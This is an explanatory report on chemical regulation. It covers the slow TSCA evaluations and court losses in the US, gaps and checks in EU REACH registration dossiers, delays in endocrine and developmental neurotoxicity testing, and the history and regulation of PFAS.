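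The May evaluation covered 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use mainly to make vinyl chloride. The EPA found an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses, but none to consumers or the general public, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). The evaluation was the first of 11 that the agency had to finish in 2026 under a legal settlement with groups that had sued over missed deadlines. The other ten were due by 31 December. At the end of June, the EPA had not published even a draft for seven of them, although it had decided in August 2020 what those evaluations would cover.

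Restrictions have taken even longer. The EPA finished evaluating HBCD, a flame retardant, in September 2020 and found an unreasonable risk. The law required it to propose restrictions within a year, but as of mid-2026 it had not done so and planned to propose them that September. The EPA proposed restrictions on the solvent 1-bromopropane four years after finishing its evaluation of the chemical, and nearly two years later they were still not final.

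Between the 2016 reform and early 2026, the agency issued final rules on ten older chemicals. Five of the chemicals went through the full process of evaluation and restriction, and all five of those rules were challenged in court. Congress had provided a faster process for the other five, which persist in the environment and build up in living things.

### Missing evidence in court

The EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, shows how much the agency still has to prove. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) recounts that in 2020 the EPA evaluated 53 uses of the chemical and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health. Under the next administration, the agency replaced these separate findings with a single one for the whole chemical and assumed that workers wore no protective equipment. The final rule, issued in 2024, banned 40 of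 the uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. Air in those workplaces could contain no more than 2 ppm of methylene chloride averaged over eight hours, compared with 25 ppm under the existing federal workplace limit.

Companies that thought the rule too strict sued, as did the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted a stricter one. In May 2025, after another change of administration, the EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had overturned the asbestos ban, struck down the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk.

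*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges held that the EPA needed a finding for each use. They also found no substantial evidence for the assumption that workers went without protective equipment, and said it conflicted with past practice and workplace safety standards. Employers are better placed than the EPA to know what their workers wear, but the missing evidence counted against the agency, as it had in the asbestos case.

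Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects because it requires the EPA to support its decisions with a strong record and to justify dismissing any evidence in that record. The agency can still regulate methylene chloride if it justifies doing so for each use separately. The 2020 evaluation suggests that the agency could find a risk in most uses, though it would also have to justify each restriction.

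In a case about the flame retardant decaBDE, one of the five chemicals on the faster route, missing evidence counted in favour of stricter rules. Environmental groups and the Yurok Tribe argued that the EPA had wrongly left several sources of exposure unregulated, including recycled plastic and wastewater. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, agreed that the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving them out. The law requires the EPA to reduce exposure to chemicals of this type as far as practicable, so the agency could not justify inaction on the grounds that exposure was low. It also claimed that regulation would cost too much, but had no studies that isolated the cost of controlling decaBDE. The EPA lost both cases for lack of evidence, but in this one the law required it to justify leaving sources of exposure unregulated.

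### Changes under way in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the EPA proposed new rules for its evaluations, the third version since 2016. It wants to judge each use separately and take workplace protections into account. According to *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026), the proposal would also let the agency leave out uses and exposures that it considers unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. The EPA says in *Assessing and Managing Chemicals under TSCA* that the changes will help it protect health "more efficiently and effectively". Narrower evaluations should be quicker, and the methylene chloride ruling supports judging each use separately. But the EPA would have to decide which exposures to leave out before fully evaluating them, and one left out by mistake could go unexamined.

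The agency is also loosening or delaying rules it has already issued. It is reconsidering its workplace limit of 0.14 ppm for perchloroethylene, another solvent (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*). In July 2026 it postponed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals (Borst, 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*). It has also delayed a requirement for manufacturers to report data on PFAS, and the requirement may not take effect until January 2027. Senate Democrats tried in August to bring the date forward, but the chamber voted them down (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

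Republicans on the responsible House and Senate committees circulated draft amendments to TSCA in early 2026. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, saying that a weaker law would expose children to toxic chemicals, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). They fear that Congress will weaken reviews that are already too easy to avoid or delay, while on the industry side Bergeson and Engler want amendments that protect health without holding back new products.

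Neither side has got a new law. Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached, and only extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats, who had received both Republican drafts coolly, then won the House and Senate in November, according to Aidala (2026) in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*. Those drafts are now less likely to pass, but the election result does not give the EPA more staff, and the agency's 2027 budget request would cut about 61 full-time positions from its TSCA staff.

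## Europe's rule that chemicals need data before sale

The European Union chose a stricter default than the United States. REACH, its main law on industrial chemicals, took effect in 2007. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making, importing or selling a chemical in quantities of a tonne or more a year until they have registered it. *No Data, No Market?* (Romano, 2018) also quotes the principle behind this rule, which is that manufacturers, importers and users must ensure their chemicals do no harm.

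TSCA had let older chemicals stay on sale without data, but REACH gave them only a temporary exemption. Companies had to register the chemicals they made in the largest amounts by 2010, and the last group by 31 May 2018.

### What a company must submit

To register a chemical, a company sends a registration dossier, a file of hazard and use information, to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. The more of the chemical the company makes or imports, the more tests the dossier must cover. The main health tests are:

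| Tonnes per year | Tests added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | Mutations and chromosome damage in mammalian cells; a 28-day study of repeated doses in animals; a screening test for effects on reproduction and development |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study of repeated doses; a study of harm before birth in one species |
| 1,000 or more | A study of harm before birth in a second species; an extended study of reproduction |

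The study of harm before birth, which MCHM lacked when it leaked into Charleston's water, becomes a standard requirement at 100 tonnes. But tonnage is only a rough guide to exposure, because a household spray made in small amounts may reach more people than a bulk chemical that never leaves a sealed plant.

Suppose three companies each make 400 tonnes a year of the same solvent, and nobody has done the 90-day study. The companies normally file together. One submits the hazard data and the others rely on it, which saves money and avoids repeating animal tests.

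The companies can fill the gap in several ways. They can propose to run the study, and register with only a plan while they wait for ECHA to examine it. They can use read-across from a similar solvent, if they explain why the two should behave alike. They can use a computer model, or combine several weaker pieces of evidence, which REACH calls "weight of evidence". Or they can claim a waiver, a legal reason for leaving the test out, such as technical impossibility or limited exposure. The law offers these options partly because it allows new animal tests only as a last resort.

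### Quick registration, slow checks

ECHA then has three weeks to do a completeness check. *The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, points out that this check does not cover the quality of the data. Few companies fail the check. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency received 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025 and checked 31% of them manually. It issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, which went to companies that had failed to supply complete data or pay the fee.

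The three solvent makers would therefore probably get their registration and start selling. ECHA would examine the quality of their data only if it picked the dossier for a compliance check. The law at first required ECHA to check at least 5% of registrations, as CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* explains. The EU later raised the minimum to 20%, and by the end of 2023 ECHA had checked 21% of full registrations, according to JD Supra (2024).

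If ECHA finds a gap in the data, it orders the companies to fill it, but they can keep selling in the meantime. If they ignore the order, ECHA asks national authorities to enforce it. CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014* mentions 44 such referrals, and 30 cases in which companies supplied the information after national authorities stepped in.

If the 90-day study shows liver damage, a national authority can carry out a substance evaluation to examine whether the solvent is a concern, and can demand more data. Authorities can then propose a restriction, which bans or limits particular uses. For the most hazardous chemicals, known as substances of very high concern, the EU can instead require authorisation, which bans all uses except those a company has permission for.

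| Step | Who has to make the case | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company, with data, an accepted substitute or a plan to test | A new chemical stays off the market |
| Compliance check | ECHA, by finding a gap and ordering the company to fill it | Sales continue |
| Substance evaluation | A national authority, by identifying a concern | Sales continue |
| Restriction | ECHA or a national authority, by justifying the limits | Sales continue |
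| Authorisation | Authorities, to put the chemical on the list; then the company, to justify its use | Use continues if the company applied on time |

The burden of proof is therefore on the company at the start, moves to the authorities once the chemical is registered, and returns to the company only under authorisation. Even then, delay favours companies, because those that applied on time could go on using the chemicals while they waited for a decision. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the European Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare draft decisions on applications, although the law allows three. The Ombudsman called the delays maladministration and later upheld the finding.

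### Did the data appear?

REACH produced information on far more chemicals than TSCA had. By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered nearly 22,000 substances in over 90,000 dossiers, according to the EEB's *Chemical Evaluation report*. In the United States, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 older chemicals by 2005.

The rule also did not stop companies from introducing new chemicals. They registered an average of 361 new substances a year between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026). This figure excludes chemicals that companies abandoned because of the cost of registering them.

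But a chemical can be registered without being tested. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, examined dossiers for chemicals made in amounts of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. They checked eight endpoints, counting everything a dossier contained on one endpoint as a single entry. They found an accepted standard test on the chemical itself in only 12% of entries. In 57%, companies relied on a waiver or a substitute for the standard test.

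Some chemicals also reach the market without registration. Inspectors in 29 countries made 2,603 checks on imported goods and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked a required registration, according to CDX's *ECHA REF-12 Results* (2025). The inspectors chose which goods to check, so the rate for all imports may be lower.

### Were the data good?

The best evidence on dossier quality comes from two studies by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, neither of which targeted dossiers that looked weak. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) assessed 1,814 dossiers for chemicals made in amounts of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. The 2020 study screened 2,053 dossiers from the next tonnage band down and examined a random sample of 500 more closely.

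Both studies covered four health endpoints and four environmental ones. The researchers first looked for an accepted standard test. If a dossier had a waiver or a substitute instead, they compared it with the criteria in the law. They left an entry undecided when judging it would have taken a longer scientific review, for example because a company had used an unusual test method. The average results across the eight endpoints were:

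| Result | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 34% | 45% |
| Non-compliant | 33% | 24% |
| Undecided | About 33% | 31% |

The researchers mostly checked whether companies had met the formal requirements, so some compliant entries may rest on poor science, and a non-compliant entry may lack only a proper explanation. An entry's compliance status does not show whether the chemical is dangerous.

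The largest-volume chemicals did worse partly because the law requires more testing for them. For harm before birth, only 19% of their entries were compliant, compared with 56% in the lower band, where companies need to test one species instead of two. Companies in the lower band also had more help from ECHA, which published its framework for assessing read-across in 2015, after the researchers had stopped collecting dossiers for the first study.

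Read-across was the most common substitute, and in the lower band it met the formal criteria 61% of the time. It failed 17% of the time, because the company had not properly explained why the two chemicals were alike or because the study of the similar chemical was inadequate. Weight-of-evidence arguments met the criteria 28% of the time and failed 24% of the time.

Companies' reasons for leaving out the 90-day study were often weak too. In the sample of 500 dossiers, companies used the rules for waiving the study in 35 entries, and 21 of those entries did not meet the conditions. Companies commonly argued that a 28-day study had shown no toxicity. Under the law, this justifies a waiver only if the chemical is also unreactive, insoluble and impossible to inhale, there is no sign that the body absorbs it, and people have limited exposure to it.

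Even a real test result could come from a different chemical than the one registered. Among the largest-volume chemicals, the material tested in the most important studies matched the registered substance in 66% of cases and did not match in 28%. In some of the mismatches, companies may have used data from a similar chemical, a practice called read-across, without labeling it as such.

### Why ECHA's own failure rates are higher

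In 2016 ECHA carried out 183 compliance checks and made 168 requests for missing information, according to HBW Insight's *ECHA Report* (2017). The EEB says 70% of the more than 2,000 dossiers that ECHA had evaluated by about 2018 failed. These figures do not show what share of all dossiers was deficient, because ECHA looked for weak ones to check.

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 dossiers are deficient. An agency checks the 200 that look worst and finds 180 deficient. That is 90% of the dossiers it checked, compared with 40% of all dossiers. The better the agency is at spotting weak dossiers, the more its results overstate how common deficiencies are.

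ECHA's rates also look high next to the German ones because they count different things. The German averages are for single entries, whereas a whole dossier fails if any required part of it is missing. If each of eight entries had a 24% chance of failing, independently of the others, the share of dossiers with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.76⁸ ≈ 89%.

Failures probably cluster in the same dossiers, which would make the true share of deficient dossiers lower, but it cannot be lower than the failure rate for the endpoint that failed most often. In the 100-to-1,000-tonne band, 46% of entries on harm to wildlife were non-compliant, so at least 46% of dossiers had a deficiency. For the largest-volume chemicals, the minimum is 61%. ECHA's targeted checks therefore overstate the general failure rate, but the German researchers' untargeted checks still found problems in about half or more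 of the dossiers.

Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, and its results for new chemicals are better. By the end of 2024 the regulator had checked 38 registrations and asked for more data on six, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)*. A year later it had checked 51, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. These numbers are small, and the checks did not cover the older chemicals that make up most of the EU's database.

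EU checks still find many gaps in the data companies submit. In 2024 ECHA carried out 313 checks on dossiers it thought might be deficient and sent companies 208 decisions requesting more data, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 its checks covered nearly 1,200 dossiers on 196 substances, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations*. Almost all of the 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file alone were deficient. Over the five years to 2025, the agency evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and asked for 6,693 pieces of missing information. By then it had checked 34.5% of high-tonnage substances.

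### Cost and animal testing

A dossier with few new tests may be consistent with the law's purpose. Each new animal study costs money and harms animals, and a good read-across argument can make one unnecessary. But the Commission's 2018 review of REACH, quoted by Romano, concluded that efforts to limit animal testing had reduced the information available about hazards.

Chemical companies also object to the overall cost of regulation. The German industry association VCI said that the EU already has one of the world's strictest chemicals laws and that companies need less bureaucracy (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The Commission has partly accepted this argument. In a separate package, it proposed simpler rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, which it expects to save the industry at least €363 million a year, according to Europalov.

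These are good reasons to think carefully before demanding more tests. They are weaker reasons to excuse the dossiers that failed the German review, because a company can often add a missing explanation or correct a mislabelled study without testing on animals. But if there is no suitable substitute for an animal test, somebody has to choose between running the test and leaving the gap in the data.

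### Why a company might file a weak dossier

In the invented example of a product that earns $60 million, testing cost the maker $12 million on average, and TSCA let the maker avoid that cost by doing nothing. REACH requires it to file a dossier, but one with a poor waiver may cost only $0.1 million.

Assume that ECHA checks 5% of dossiers at random and always recognises a weak one. A maker that gets caught must then run the test after all, at the same average cost of $12 million, and pay a penalty of F million. On average, the weak dossier costs

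0.1 + 0.05 × (12 + F) million dollars.

This is less than the $12 million cost of testing unless F, the penalty in millions of dollars, exceeds about 226, nearly four times what the product earns. Below that, a maker that cares only about profit will file the weak dossier. Even the threat of a ban would not be enough to change this, because a 5% chance of losing $60 million costs $3 million on average, far less than testing.

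If ECHA checked more dossiers, a smaller penalty would be enough. At a 20% check rate, the penalty would need to be $47.5 million. Losing the right to sell would also be just enough, since a weak dossier would then cost 0.1 + (0.2 × 60) = $12.1 million. If ECHA checked every dossier, it would not need a penalty, because a maker that submitted a weak dossier would have to test anyway and would have wasted the $0.1 million it spent on that dossier.

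The calculation leaves out several things that matter. ECHA targets suspicious dossiers, so a weak one is more likely to be checked than an average one. Companies that register together can share the cost of a test, and some would test anyway. But a company that gets caught may already have earned money from the product for years, which makes a weak dossier more attractive.

Some evidence suggests that the incentives to keep good data are weak. Romano quotes the Commission's finding that only 25% of dossier owners regularly reviewed their data, and that half of all updates came at ECHA's request. The Food Packaging Forum reported a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for keeping their dossiers up to date and 18% were breaking the rules on updates. Neither finding shows how many companies file weak dossiers on purpose, and some may misunderstand complicated rules.

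### From data to decisions

Santos and colleagues calculated the median time for each step of regulation from ECHA's files on 1,109 chemicals. A restriction took about five years and authorisation about nine. Adding the earlier steps of evaluating a chemical and deciding how to regulate it brought the totals to 19 years and 3 months for a restriction and 22 years and 11 months for authorisation.

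These totals assume that a chemical goes through every step, one after another. Authorities do not always do this, and the law does not require one of the steps, an assessment of regulatory needs. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the time a typical chemical takes. But even the five years for a restriction is far longer than the three weeks ECHA has to check a new registration.

Missing data caused some of the delay. According to the EEB, by the end of 2018 national authorities had asked for more information on 126 of the 196 substances under evaluation, which could stretch the process to seven to nine years. The EEB argues that poor dossiers shift the burden of proof back to the authorities. ECHA partly agrees. The agency said in a statement quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *EEB at this pace the EU will take centuries to regulate chemicals* that it must confirm hazards before anyone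 can act on them, which often requires more data.

But authorities were also slow when they had enough data. They had completed 94 evaluations by the end of 2018 and concluded that 46 of the substances were not safe as currently used. They had started to act on only 12 of these, mostly by proposing new classifications and warning labels.

ECHA's figures for 2021 to 2025 show some improvement. CIRS Group reports that authorities published about 24 evaluation conclusions a year and largely cleared the backlog. They also added 44 substances to the list of substances of very high concern, bringing the total to 253. But ECHA's committees completed only 11 opinions on restrictions in the five years, and a large number of applications to use chromium(VI) compounds delayed authorisation.

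More data does not always lead to a restriction, nor should it. In 2025 ECHA finished three assessments after compliance checks had produced new information, and each time concluded that no further measures were needed. It also screened 119 substances newly registered at more than 100 tonnes and found that 18 might need stricter classification or restriction.

In April 2022, the EU tried to speed up restrictions with a plan covering 22 priority substances or groups (Euro Weekly News, *Spain could feel impact as EU's largest toxic chemicals crackdown falls behind*, 2026). Four years later, environmental groups found that the Commission had not started on seven of them (e-mc2.gr, *Largest-ever ban on toxic chemicals in EU hit by 'extremely frustrating' delays*, 2026). The Commission, however, reported in July 2026 that 11 restrictions had been adopted since 2022 and six more were in the final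 stages (EU Chemicals Platform, *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries*, 2026).

### The revision that did not happen

In 2020 the European Commission promised to revise REACH. One option it studied, according to its *REACH* page, was to let authorities revoke the registrations of companies that broke the rules. In the invented example, revocation would have made weak dossiers unprofitable once ECHA checked 20% of them.

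The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose a revision. She said reopening the law would not help when companies needed certainty. Chemical industry groups and the German government had warned about competitiveness. In a March report quoted in CIRS Group's *Official announcement EU REACH comprehensive revision plan* (2026), the German government predicted "negative chain reactions".

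Environmental groups opposed the decision and blamed lobbying. One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). The count shows that industry had better access to the Commission, but not whether the meetings influenced the decision.

The Commission can still amend the technical annexes of REACH without a vote in the European Parliament. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) notes that the Commission could require more data on chemicals made in small amounts this way, but probably could not make companies register polymers. Roswall also promised better enforcement, particularly at the EU's borders. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory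 factor* (2026) reported that no major changes were likely soon.

In December 2025, the British government also confirmed plans to postpone companies' deadlines for submitting data under UK REACH from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

### Did exposure fall?

It is not clear whether REACH has reduced people's overall exposure to harmful chemicals. ECHA said in June 2026 that quicker identification of dangerous substances was contributing to lower emissions and exposure, but its statement, reproduced by Certifico (2026), included no measurements. Restrictions probably reduced exposure to the chemicals they covered, at least where companies obeyed them. The overall effect also depends on what companies used instead.

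Santos and colleagues write that three-quarters of the chemicals used in Europe, by volume, are hazardous, and that this share has hardly changed since 2004. But the share measures hazard, not exposure. Exposure could have fallen if factories contained the same chemicals better, or risen if more of them ended up in consumer products.

The registration dossiers cannot show whether REACH reduced exposure either. The German researchers found that 266 of the 1,814 dossiers for the largest-volume chemicals lacked a required description of how the chemical might reach the environment. They looked more closely at 26 dossiers with good data on related endpoints. Seven had inadequate information on exposure, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the other 19. To measure REACH's effect on exposure, scientists would need repeated measurements of chemicals in people, air and water, starting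 before companies had to register them.

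## Hazards for which no accepted test existed

A company can meet every data requirement in REACH without finding out whether its product disrupts hormones or harms the developing brain. A company that makes 400 tonnes of a solvent a year must supply a 90-day animal study, but the standard list does not include a full study of brain development at any tonnage. A dossier without one complies with the law, so a compliance check will not reveal the gap. Putting the burden of proof on producers does not help, because they only have to supply the data on the list.

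National authorities can ask for other tests when they evaluate a substance. But they first need grounds for concern, and then a method whose results they can defend if the company disputes them.

### From suspicion to restriction

A harm can take decades to get onto the list. Oestrogen makes the uterus grow, so researchers can look for oestrogen-like chemicals by dosing young female rats for a few days and weighing the uterus. Scientists were already doing this in the 1930s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries agree common methods for testing chemicals, did not adopt the test as an official guideline until 2007.

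The OECD had begun validating the method in 1998. In a validation study, several laboratories test the same coded samples, without knowing which chemicals are supposed to cause the effect. The organisers check whether the laboratories' results agree and are correct. Member countries then have to agree on the text of a guideline. Once they have, they accept each other's results, so a company does not have to repeat a study for every country where it sells.

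Even then, no company has to run the test until a government requires it.

| Step | Who usually pays | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a method | Research funders, sometimes companies | Researchers |
| Validation | Governments, with help from industry laboratories | Validation bodies and regulators |
| International guideline | Governments | OECD member countries, by consensus |
| Legal data requirement | Governments | Legislators and regulators |
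| Results | The producer | The producer, under the regulator's rules |
| Restriction | Governments prepare the case, producers bear the cost | Regulators, subject to the courts |

Producers usually leave others to pay for most of the work until the test is compulsory. The US EPA has paid the research contractor Battelle since 2001 to work on endocrine tests. Under the latest five-year agreement, Battelle and two other firms compete for up to $44 million of work, according to Indian Chemical News' *EPA awards Battelle new contract to investigate endocrine disrupting chemicals*.

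There are good reasons to validate a test before using it. An unreliable test would flag harmless chemicals and miss dangerous ones, and companies could easily challenge restrictions based on it. But the chemicals usually stay on sale during validation.

The EPA has tried to shorten the wait. In June 2026 it introduced a simpler process for outsiders to nominate non-animal methods, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The methods it had just accepted included tests for eye damage, skin allergy and reactions to light. Tests for those harms already existed, so the new methods mainly save time and animals.

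### Thirty years of endocrine screening

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise disturb hormones. A small disturbance during pregnancy can have lasting effects. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to test all pesticides for oestrogen-like effects in humans, using "appropriate validated test systems". The EPA set up its Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program in 1998, within the legal deadline, but did not issue its first test orders until 2009.

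The programme has two tiers. The first consists of 11 tests, six in living animals and five in cells or tissues, for signs that a chemical interacts with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. The second tests whether the chemical causes harm, and at what dose. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) explains that the agency chose these three hormone systems because they were among the best studied. Vertebrates have about 50 known hormones, so a chemical could pass all 11 tests and still disrupt a hormone that the tests don't cover.

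The EPA's internal auditor reported in *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011) that, after 14 years, the programme had not determined whether any chemical was a potential endocrine disruptor. In 2015 the EPA published first-tier results for 52 chemicals and recommended further tests on 18, but the work nearly stopped after that.

A second audit, *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), found that the agency had ordered second-tier human health studies for only two pesticides and had not received the results. It had ordered no second-tier wildlife studies. Congress had directed it to issue 25 orders a year from a second list, which eventually contained 109 chemicals, but the agency had issued none. One employee said that former leaders had told staff to act as if the programme had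 lost its funding, although Congress was still paying for it. The number of registered pesticides had grown from 890 to 1,315, and the 52 original test orders covered about 4% of them.

The auditors also objected to how the EPA was reanalysing its results. The agency applied a new method to the 17 pesticides it had flagged for wildlife tests, and provisionally decided that none needed them. It did not apply the method to the 35 it had cleared. Reanalysing only the flagged pesticides can remove false alarms, but it cannot find a harmful chemical that the first analysis missed.

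In its defence, the EPA says in a 2025 announcement that it lacked quick and affordable methods for testing thousands of chemicals. But it could also act through its ordinary reviews, and between 1999 and 2009 it regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of endocrine effects found that way. The shortage of methods is a reasonable explanation for the delay before 2009, but it does not explain why the agency failed to follow up results it already had in 2015.

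Farmworker and environmental groups sued the EPA in 2022, according to *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), by the Center for Food Safety, one of the groups. In 2023 the EPA began to rebuild the programme, using data it already had and computer models that could replace four of the 11 tests. The agency announced that it had adequate oestrogen and androgen data on 86 of 403 conventional pesticides. By the time the parties settled in December 2024, the EPA had demanded data on 24 high-priority pesticides that had shown signs of activity.

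Most of the other pesticides are still waiting. The EPA divided them into those the models had not scored and those that showed no activity, but generally left both groups to the same routine reviews. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists more than 250. A few need no more data, and by 31 March 2026 the agency had demanded data on one. The routine reviews are also late. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, said the EPA had finished about 150 of the 726 due by the end of September.

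The European Union banned endocrine-disrupting pesticides in principle in 2009, before it had agreed how to identify them. The European Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for setting criteria. Sweden sued, and an EU court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law on biocides. The criteria, which took effect in 2018, require evidence of a harmful effect, evidence that the chemical acts on hormones, and a plausible link between the two.

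In 2023 the EU added endocrine disruption to the hazard classes that companies must use on labels. Companies had to apply the new classes to new substances from May 2025 and to substances already on the market by November 2026. But companies classify chemicals from existing data and do not have to run new tests, so a chemical that nobody has tested can be sold without an endocrine warning. The Commission had planned to add endocrine data to REACH in the revision it abandoned in April 2026.

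### Effects on the developing brain

An accepted animal test does exist for developmental neurotoxicity, which is damage to the developing brain. The EPA published a guideline for it in 1991, and the OECD adopted one in 2007. Researchers dose rats during pregnancy and nursing, then test the offspring's movement, learning and memory and examine their brains. The OECD version calls for about 80 litters, divided equally among three dose groups and a control group. A study can cost around a million dollars.

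Regulators therefore seldom require it, and usually only when another study gives cause for concern. Most other studies, however, do not test the learning or behaviour of animals exposed before birth. Laboratories have run the full study on fewer than 200 chemicals, mostly pesticides. In a 2014 review of the human evidence in *The Lancet Neurology*, the physicians Grandjean and Landrigan counted 214 industrial chemicals known to damage the human nervous system but only 11 known to damage its development. The second number is probably low partly because few researchers have looked for developmental damage.

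Cell-based tests could make it cheaper to check whether chemicals harm brain development. In 2023 the OECD described a battery of 17 tests, many of them using human cells. Each covers a step in brain development, such as cells dividing, moving into place, growing extensions or forming networks that fire together. The cells have no placenta, hormone system or behaviour, so the battery cannot reproduce everything that might go wrong. The OECD published it with guidance on interpreting the results, but this guidance is not a test guideline that companies must follow.

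In a 2020 evaluation for the European Food Safety Authority, an early version of the battery caught about 83% of the chemicals known to harm brain development and correctly cleared about 88% of those thought harmless. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 untested chemicals were harmful, the battery would catch 83 of them but also flag 108 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. About 2% of the chemicals it cleared (17 of 809) would be harmful. A regulator could reasonably use these results to choose which chemicals to study next, but would have trouble defending a ban based on them alone.

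Even when a test is run, some regulators may not see the result. In 2023, the Swedish researchers Mie and Rudén compared pesticide files and found 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had given to the EPA, nine of which they had not given to the EU authorities.

### What the makers of PFAS knew

The most serious known case of withheld evidence involves PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. 3M made two of the best known, PFOS and PFOA, and sold PFOA to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff describe the companies' internal documents in *The Devil They Knew* (2023). In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology reported that Teflon materials could enlarge rats' livers at low doses. By 1970 DuPont had evidence that PFOA was highly toxic when inhaled.

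In 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont checked the babies of its workers and found defects in two. There were too few births to prove a cause, but the company also learned that PFOA could pass from a mother's blood to her baby. In 1984 it found the chemical in tap water near the plant.

The EPA learned of these findings much later. In 1998, 3M told the agency that PFOS was present in the blood of the general population, and in 2000 the company announced that it would stop making the chemical. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill, sent the EPA a large set of DuPont's documents in 2001. The EPA then accused DuPont of illegally withholding the evidence on PFOA in pregnancy and drinking water. In 2005, DuPont settled without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million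 on environmental projects.

TSCA required companies to report substantial risks, but the company holding a study made the initial decision about whether it had to be reported. The EPA could hardly question that decision without having seen the study.

Better measurement made the problem harder to ignore. Two academics had found signs of fluorinated chemicals in donated blood in the 1970s, but laboratories could not reliably measure individual PFAS at the low levels found in most people until the late 1990s. CDC surveys then found PFOA and PFOS in nearly everyone tested. About 69,000 people near the West Virginia plant joined a health study under a legal settlement with DuPont, and most gave blood. By 2012 an independent panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

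From 2013 to 2015 the EPA had water companies test for six PFAS. It set its first enforceable PFAS limits in 2024, including 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS. In May 2025 it said it would keep those two limits, delay compliance with them until 2031, and withdraw the limits on several other PFAS.

Blood surveys also show how exposure changed, which nobody knows for REACH as a whole. According to ATSDR, average PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% between 1999 and 2018, and PFOA levels by more than 70%. Manufacturers phased out both chemicals in this period, and researchers could follow the decline because the surveys began before the phase-out.

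### Regulating PFAS as a class

Those declines covered two chemicals, which manufacturers often replaced with other PFAS. *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), by the European Court of Auditors, reports that about 10,000 PFAS exist and that companies make and use more than 1,400. The EU takes about five years to restrict one, and manufacturers often switch to another already on sale. At that pace, restricting 1,400 in batches of 50 would take 140 years.

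The auditors found that EU law had not produced enough information to judge the hazards of most PFAS, and that the principle of "no data, no market" had largely not been applied to them in practice. Huppe (2026) reports in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* that most PFAS are not registered under REACH.

The case for regulating PFAS as a class rests on their shared persistence, which scientists can measure. These chemicals, or the products they break down into, last for a very long time, so continued releases build up in soil and water. If one later proves toxic, it will be hard to remove. On this view, authorities can act on persistence without waiting for toxicity studies of every chemical.

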